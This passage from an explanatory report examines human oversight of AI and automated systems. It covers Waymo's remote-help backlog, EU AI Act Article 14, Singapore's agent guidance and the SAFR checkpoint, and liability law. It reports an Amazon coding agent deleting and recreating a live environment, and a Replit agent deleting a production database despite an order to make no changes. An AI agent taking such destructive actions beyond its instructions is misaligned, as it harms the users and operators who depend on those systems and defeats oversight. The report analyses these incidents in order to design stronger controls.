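Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that it had made two main changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At the hearing, Cooper added that the company could bring in more staff during major incidents, though he couldn't say how many.

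Reducing the number of requests is the more effective change. In the example, cutting them by just over half would reduce demand to 140 a minute, which would have the same effect as hiring 80 more people. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days. A rule that produces a handful of questions when a fleet is small can produce hundreds a minute when it is large, so a deployer needs to revisit its escalation rules as its fleet grows.

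But the change removes some human checks at a time when junctions are unusually dangerous, with police directing traffic by hand and other drivers behaving unpredictably. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes a choice between being cautious, at the risk of obstructing traffic, and driving through so that others can move. The best evidence would be how often remote staff told a car at a dark signal to wait when it would otherwise have gone. If they did so once in 10,000 requests, the confirmations prevented very little, but at once in 50, fewer confirmations could mean more crashes.

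Marking blackouts also doesn't help when cars stall for other reasons. CBS News reports that several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Some reportedly ran out of battery power, and tow trucks took hours to get through the congestion. In November, more Waymo cars stalled in heavy rain, and the company halted its service for a day. These stoppages may not have involved a queue for remote staff, but they too had a common cause that affected many cars at once.

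Waymo paused its service before the next storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), which is close to what Koopman had recommended. Pausing in advance works for a forecast storm, but a power cut comes without notice, so the company still needs a way to detect early signs of trouble and a rule for when to stop.

### What California's regulators did

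The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. In April 2026 it adopted new rules, which it had begun preparing before the power cut. Since 1 July, each company has had to run an emergency line answered within 30 seconds by someone who knows the car's situation. Remote staff must have training and a driving licence, and must be able to immobilise a car.

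The rules also require companies to report immobilisations, including whether several cars stopped at the same time. But a stop counts as an immobilisation only if the car was in a traffic lane and somebody had to retrieve or drive it. In more than 96% of the 1,593 long stops on 20 December, the car eventually drove on, so at most about 60 would have counted. The Public Utilities Commission separately collects figures on stops of two minutes or more. Waymo normally claims confidentiality for these figures but disclosed the December total voluntarily.

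The Assembly's briefing mentions a 30-second limit for answering a firefighter but no limit for answering a car's request. Limiting how long cars wait would address the December failure more directly. For example, a company might have to take cars off the road whenever their average wait exceeded one minute.

The DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, service area or hours, where before it could only suspend or revoke the permit. It soon imposed such a restriction on Waymo. KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reports that in November the DMV barred the company from California's freeways after its cars, in separate incidents, tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic and entered a closed construction area.

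Cities have much less power. When Waymo applied to expand, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the San Francisco power cut. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission rejected the objection as outside the scope of their review, since road safety is the DMV's job (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). They approved the expansion in August, after asking Waymo for more information on how it protects riders during disruptions. A city may have to clear stalled cars from its streets, but it can't set conditions on how many people Waymo has ready to help those cars.

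The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) looked at the whole industry and says it found a "patchwork of safety practices" and little openness about remote staff.

### A deleted environment at Amazon

Customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use a service called Cost Explorer to track their spending. In mid-December 2025, it went down for 13 hours in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had been working on the system. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the agent decided to delete the system and recreate it.

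The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. One of them said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention" and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It stressed that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The company also told Reuters that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

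The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon first told the Financial Times that the incident hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS. The December outage is better documented, because Amazon accepts that it happened and that the engineer had too much access.

### Which approvals applied to the agent

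Amazon had at least two safeguards that could have stopped the deletion. By default, Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action", according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which reproduces the Financial Times' text. Another person also normally approved an engineer's changes.

Neither worked in December. Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. A second person's approval would normally have been required, but the engineer didn't need it, so Kiro didn't either. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

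It is less clear what happened to the first safeguard. The engineer may have turned off Kiro's requests for approval, approved a whole plan without reading it closely, or approved this step by mistake. The remedy depends on which happened. If he turned the requests off, Amazon could prevent engineers from doing that on live systems. If he approved the deletion, the agent did escalate, but his review was ineffective.

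Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. It says it did this to learn from the event, not because the impact was large. The change suggests that, before the outage, an engineer with the wrong permissions could reach a live system without a colleague's approval.

### Testing the two explanations

Two hypothetical cases support Amazon's claim that the access controls were a cause. If the engineer had typed the same commands himself, the system would have accepted them and the service would still have gone down. If he had held narrower permissions, Kiro couldn't have deleted anything important.

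They don't show that the agent's involvement was a coincidence. It would be a coincidence only if an engineer with the same permissions and the same problem were about as likely to delete the live system. An experienced engineer might have looked for a smaller repair or asked a colleague first. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures that would allow a comparison.

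Giving an agent the same permissions as a person can be more dangerous, even if the agent's error rate is no higher, because the agent works faster. Suppose both make one destructive mistake in every 10,000 changes. An engineer who makes ten changes a day would make one every 1,000 working days, or about four years. An agent that makes 500 changes a day would make one every 20 working days. Permissions that were tolerable for the engineer may therefore be far too broad for an agent that inherits them.

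The newspaper's account also has weaknesses. Its sources are anonymous, and saying that the agent "decided" to delete a system can distract from the people at Amazon who chose to let the tool inherit an engineer's access and who configured that engineer's role. This matters because an AI agent can't bear the consequences of an outage.

"User error" is also a doubtful name for what Amazon describes. If the engineer's permissions were broader than expected, he may not have known about them, and setting them correctly may have been someone else's job. Blaming him could make him a moral crumple zone for a decision about how the company gives agents access. However, Amazon didn't name him, and it announced a safeguard that changed the system rather than telling staff to be more careful.

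### Instructions and enforced limits

An incident at Replit, which offers an AI coding agent, shows why telling an agent to be careful isn't enough. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, said the agent had deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

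Lemkin's order could work only if the agent followed it. An agent may misread an instruction, lose track of it during a long task, or treat a later step as an exception. Replit's remedy was a limit that the system enforces. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if it misreads or ignores an instruction.

A request for confirmation, such as Kiro's, can be an instruction to the model or a block enforced by software. A language model that has only been told to ask first may fail to do so. If the software holds back the action until somebody approves it, the agent can't skip the step, although a user may still be able to turn it off or approve the action without checking it. Permissions are the firmest of these controls, but only if someone has set them correctly, and nobody at Amazon had done so.

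Amazon could give a coding agent its own identity, as CISA and its partners advise for industrial plants, and fewer permissions than the engineer using it has. The agent could, for example, read any log and build a new environment next to the old one, but would need a second person's approval to delete anything live.

Requiring peer review of everything the agent does would recreate Waymo's problem. If each review takes three minutes, 500 changes a day need 25 hours of work, and reviewers would soon start approving changes without reading them. If only 2% of the changes would delete or overwrite something live, reviewing just those takes half an hour. Even that queue could grow suddenly in a large outage, when many engineers and their agents need urgent repairs approved. Amazon would need reserve reviewers for this, and an agent should leave the live system as it is while its request is waiting.

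## What European and Singaporean rules ask of human oversight

Amazon decided for itself when a change to a live system needed a second person's approval, and it tightened its rule only after an outage. European and Singaporean authorities want companies to arrange human oversight of some AI systems before something goes wrong. The EU has made this a legal duty but has postponed the date it takes effect. Singapore relies mostly on guidance, which explains in more detail than the EU law does when an agent's action should go to a person.

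### What the EU's AI Act will require

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has special rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of them, including systems for emergency patient triage, for scoring individuals' credit, and for hiring, managing or dismissing workers. It also covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

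Chemical production isn't on the list, so a European plant with the same AI controller as the Yokkaichi plant would probably fall outside the infrastructure category, though rules for AI in machinery might apply. It is also unclear whether a consumer chatbot that advises someone to stay at home counts as a triage system. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. Credit scoring involves profiling, so a bank couldn't exempt its model by having an officer sign each decision.

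None of these duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery and medical devices.

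The text of the oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies first to the provider, the Act's term for a developer. The provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
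- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

The last requirement is stricter than a stop button alone, because the system must also be in a safe state once it halts. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine, for example, does not meet that condition.

Article 14 requires human approval in advance only for remote biometric identification, where two people must usually verify a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A bank whose agent sends refusals immediately might therefore comply if an officer can find the wrong ones and reverse them. Article 22 of the GDPR would still restrict decisions that the agent makes alone.

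The requirement about over-reliance looks like the weakest of the five, because being aware of the risk may not change what people do. Doctors in the Pakistani trial followed planted errors despite their training, and the JRC's participants followed a model as often with a warning as without one.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a serious enough risk, and normally keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide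 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A reviewer needs competence, authority, information and time. The Act names competence and authority, and Article 14 covers much of the information, but the Act doesn't mention time. A bank could train its loan officer well, let him reverse any refusal, and still give him only 48 seconds per case. A regulator could argue that the system must be one people can oversee "effectively", or that necessary support includes enough time, but that argument might not succeed.

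The Act also leaves room for dispute about what evidence a company needs. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a website the Commission hosts, argues that figures for a whole system can't show that someone could oversee a particular action. It proposes showing the overseer how uncertain each risk estimate is. An estimated risk of 40% might have a range of 35% to 45% or of 15% to 85%, and the wider range gives a stronger reason to escalate. The proposal is sensible, but Article 14 itself doesn't mention risk scores or intervals.

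### What binds in Singapore

Singapore has published three relevant documents. The first is the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. The minister for digital development launched it at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The other two come from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, which wrote the third with industry.

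| Document | Who it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Any organisation deploying agents in Singapore | Voluntary |
| Guidelines on AI Risk Management | All financial institutions | Supervisory expectations, from October 2027 and October 2028 |
| Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) | Financial institutions that use agents | Industry white paper with no regulatory force |

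IMDA's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) points out. If a company's agent breaks the law, the company can't defend itself by arguing that the framework was optional.

The framework recommends limiting an agent's tools and making it follow a set procedure. According to a summary on Mondaq, a person should approve sensitive actions before the agent carries them out, and the approval requests should be easy to understand and give enough context. IMDA also warns, as quoted in Computer Weekly, that people tend to over-trust a system that has worked reliably. A second Mondaq article adds that organisations should regularly audit their human oversight. Such an audit could reveal whether overseers had stopped checking, whereas the AI Act requires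 only that they be able to remain aware of automation bias.

MAS's guidelines, issued on 7 October 2026, cover every form of AI. Breaching them isn't an offence in itself, but MAS can take a breach into account when assessing how risky an institution is. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that institutions should meet the expectations on board oversight and risk assessment from October 2027, and those on controls by October 2028. Human oversight is among the controls due by October 2028, according to the Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026). MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

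The guidelines assign responsibility more clearly than they define human oversight. A financial institution remains accountable for AI in its services even if another company built or runs it. It must keep an inventory of its AI uses that names the people accountable for them, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). Naming those people resembles Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls than tasks such as proofreading emails.

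When an institution assesses a system's risk, it must also consider how much autonomy it has given the system. This is reasonable, but it could encourage a bank to add an approval step just to make an agent look less autonomous. If the reviewer approves everything, the step lowers the agent's risk rating without reducing the risk.

### How SAFR checks an agent's action

Of the three documents, SAFR is the most specific about when an agent should escalate. MAS published it in July 2026 with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. It places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and the resulting action, such as a payment or a loan approval.

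The agent first declares what it proposes to do, why, and on what evidence. As Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains, software then checks the agent's identity against a register and compares the proposed action with the institution's rules, which may come from regulation, company policy or the customer's instructions. The software can then deny the action, hold it until a person approves, allow it, or allow it but flag it for monitoring. The last option lets a bank review the action afterwards, so it suits reversible actions.

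The identity check would help with the agent's inherited permissions, one of Amazon's problems, but only if the bank's systems can tell agents apart. Treblle, which sells software for managing connections between systems, points out that a register can't help if an agent and a human developer look identical in the logs.

Every decision goes into a log designed to expose tampering. *Article 14 at runtime* suggests a simple method for the AI Act's logging duty, in which each entry includes a code calculated from the previous one. If someone alters an entry, the codes no longer match. The log can show that nobody changed the agent's stated reason, but not that the reason was true.

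Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the checkpoint. The agent can produce the record itself before it acts, or a gateway can intercept the commands the agent sends to other systems. A gateway seems safer if the agent fails to follow its instructions, provided every command must pass through the gateway. However, the gateway may receive only an amount and an account number, without the reasons a reviewer needs. A bank could use both methods and have the gateway block any command that arrives without a record.

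### One large transfer under both regimes

Suppose a company uses its bank's AI agent to pay suppliers. A fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails a $400,000 invoice for a real order, with new account details. The agent matches the invoice to the order and prepares to pay the new account.

The AI Act probably wouldn't require anyone to check this payment, even after December 2027. Annex III covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but not those that pay a company's bills. Other EU rules would help a little. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the recipient's name matches the account number before a euro transfer, and warn the payer if it doesn't. This protects the company only if whoever receives the warning acts on it, and in this case that might be the agent.

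Even if the agent did count as high-risk, Article 14 has no rule on when the agent must ask a person. An overseer could stop the agent under Article 14, but might not look until an hour later, after the fraudster had moved the money.

Under SAFR, the agent would have to declare the payment before making it. Suppose the bank's rules let the agent make routine payments but require a person to approve any payment over $50,000 to a new account. The software holds the transfer, however confident the agent is. The reviewer phones the supplier on a number from the company's own records, learns that its account hasn't changed, and rejects the payment. The log records the proposal, the rule that stopped it and the rejection.

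The escalation threshold supports this rule. If the review costs $40 and a mistake would lose the whole $400,000, the agent should pay without asking only if it is at least 99.99% likely to be right. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, likewise says that a large transfer to a new recipient calls for human judgement. He argues that an agent that only assembles documents may not need the same check.

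A fraudster who guessed the limit could still evade the rule by sending ten invoices for $40,000 each, so the bank should also limit the total that the agent can pay to a new account. The rule would also fail if the reviewer only compared the invoice with the order, because they match and he would approve the payment. He needs the phone call because it gives him evidence that the agent didn't have.

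SAFR therefore handles this transfer better than the AI Act, but no bank has to adopt it. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of future guidance. In *Singapore* (2026), Charltons Quantum predicts that it will become a supervisory expectation anyway, because earlier MAS projects with industry did. For now, a bank that let its agent pay the fraudster without a check wouldn't breach SAFR. From October 2028, MAS will expect controls, including human oversight, in proportion to the risk, so the bank would have more to explain.

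### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Both regimes assume that a person can oversee an AI system if the company sets up the oversight properly. Ben Green (2022) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people generally can't do what the policies require.

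Green's second objection is that such policies can do harm. If officials believe that a human check makes an algorithm safe, they may adopt one they would otherwise have rejected as inaccurate or unfair. When the algorithm then hurts someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who should have caught the mistake. Elish's moral crumple zones form this way, and Green adds that the law may help create them.

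A bank could use Article 14 to justify approving a flawed credit model. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 5% of applicants, and the compliance team accepts this because a loan officer can override it. If the officer catches one wrong refusal in ten, the rate falls only to 4.5%, and the team can blame the officer for the errors that remain.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. A private bank can't easily hold a public vote on its payment software, but it could give the same evidence to its regulator.

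The AI Act partly meets Green's standard. Providers must assess the oversight measures a system needs and include that assessment in its technical documentation. However, for most Annex III systems the provider checks its own compliance. A provider could document a clear screen, a training course and an override button without measuring how many errors reviewers catch. IMDA's advice to audit oversight regularly is closer to Green's standard, but the advice is voluntary.

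Pan also wants evidence, although he is much more favourable to agents than Green is. He suggests recording where reviewers catch serious problems, change an action, or only cause delay. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Companies therefore have a financial reason to remove checks that don't work, but also to dismiss checks before testing them properly.

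### Why keep a human check anyway

A check can be worth its cost even if reviewers almost never intervene. Suppose the bank's reviewers examine 5,000 large payments to new accounts each year, at $40 per review. Ten are fraudulent, averaging $400,000 each, and the reviewers stop six. The reviews cost $200,000 and prevent $2.4 million in losses if the bank couldn't have recovered the money, even though approving 99.9% of the payments may look like rubber-stamping. Stopping one such fraud every two years would cover the cost.

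These figures also show why Green's standard is hard to meet. With six catches out of ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, so the bank would have to plant many fake invoices before it could rely on the check. A new agent may also make mistakes that nobody thought to imitate.

Requiring evidence before use is also difficult in practice, because some evidence can come only from use. In the first phase of Utah's trial, the state could collect data while physicians still approved every renewal, which suggests a way around this problem. Green's demand for evidence would be most useful when the state decides whether to end those approvals.

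A human reviewer who catches few errors can still help people in other ways, such as by hearing the van buyer's appeal. Pan notes that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even where reviewers rarely intervene. But that purpose should be explicit, since a person who hears appeals does little for applicants who never learn they have grounds to appeal.

Green's argument is therefore a good reason not to count an untested reviewer as a safeguard, but a weaker reason to remove the reviewer. A bank could keep the officer but approve the credit model only if its error rate would be acceptable without him. Where the error rate can't be acceptable without review, as with large transfers, the bank should have to show how many errors its reviewers catch.

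### Who pays when oversight fails

The Singapore Consensus report on AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) argues that better safety methods aren't enough without stronger incentives and accountability. One incentive is having to compensate people for harm. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 gives an injured person a right to compensation, so in the EU that right depends on other laws.

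The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue when they were harmed by someone's carelessness with AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the carelessness caused the AI's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who sue a careless deployer therefore still rely mainly on national law.

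The EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

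The directive covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. The company that paid the fraudster couldn't use it to recover its $400,000, and the van buyer couldn't claim for the work she lost. She might have a claim under the GDPR if the credit bureau's handling of her data broke that law.

A patient injured by a faulty triage tool has a better chance of compensation. Suppose the tool rates her sepsis as minor and a busy nurse accepts the rating. Under the directive, the developer can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the nurse should have overridden the tool, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. The nurse may still face blame at work.

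The law is less clear when the patient is the only person who can override the system. A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so a chatbot's developer might argue that a user with worsening symptoms should have gone to hospital. The developer couldn't rely on a term that made users accept the advice at their "sole risk", because the directive bars manufacturers from excluding their liability by contract. But the directive doesn't treat information as a product, so courts may have to decide whether dangerous medical advice is a defect in the chatbot's software or only bad information.

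The AI Act's oversight rules could eventually make some of these claims easier to prove. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A triage tool whose design left nurses unable to interpret or override its ratings might breach Article 14 and so be presumed defective. Because of the postponement, however, patients can't rely on Article 14 this way until at least December 2027, a year after the new liability rules begin to apply.
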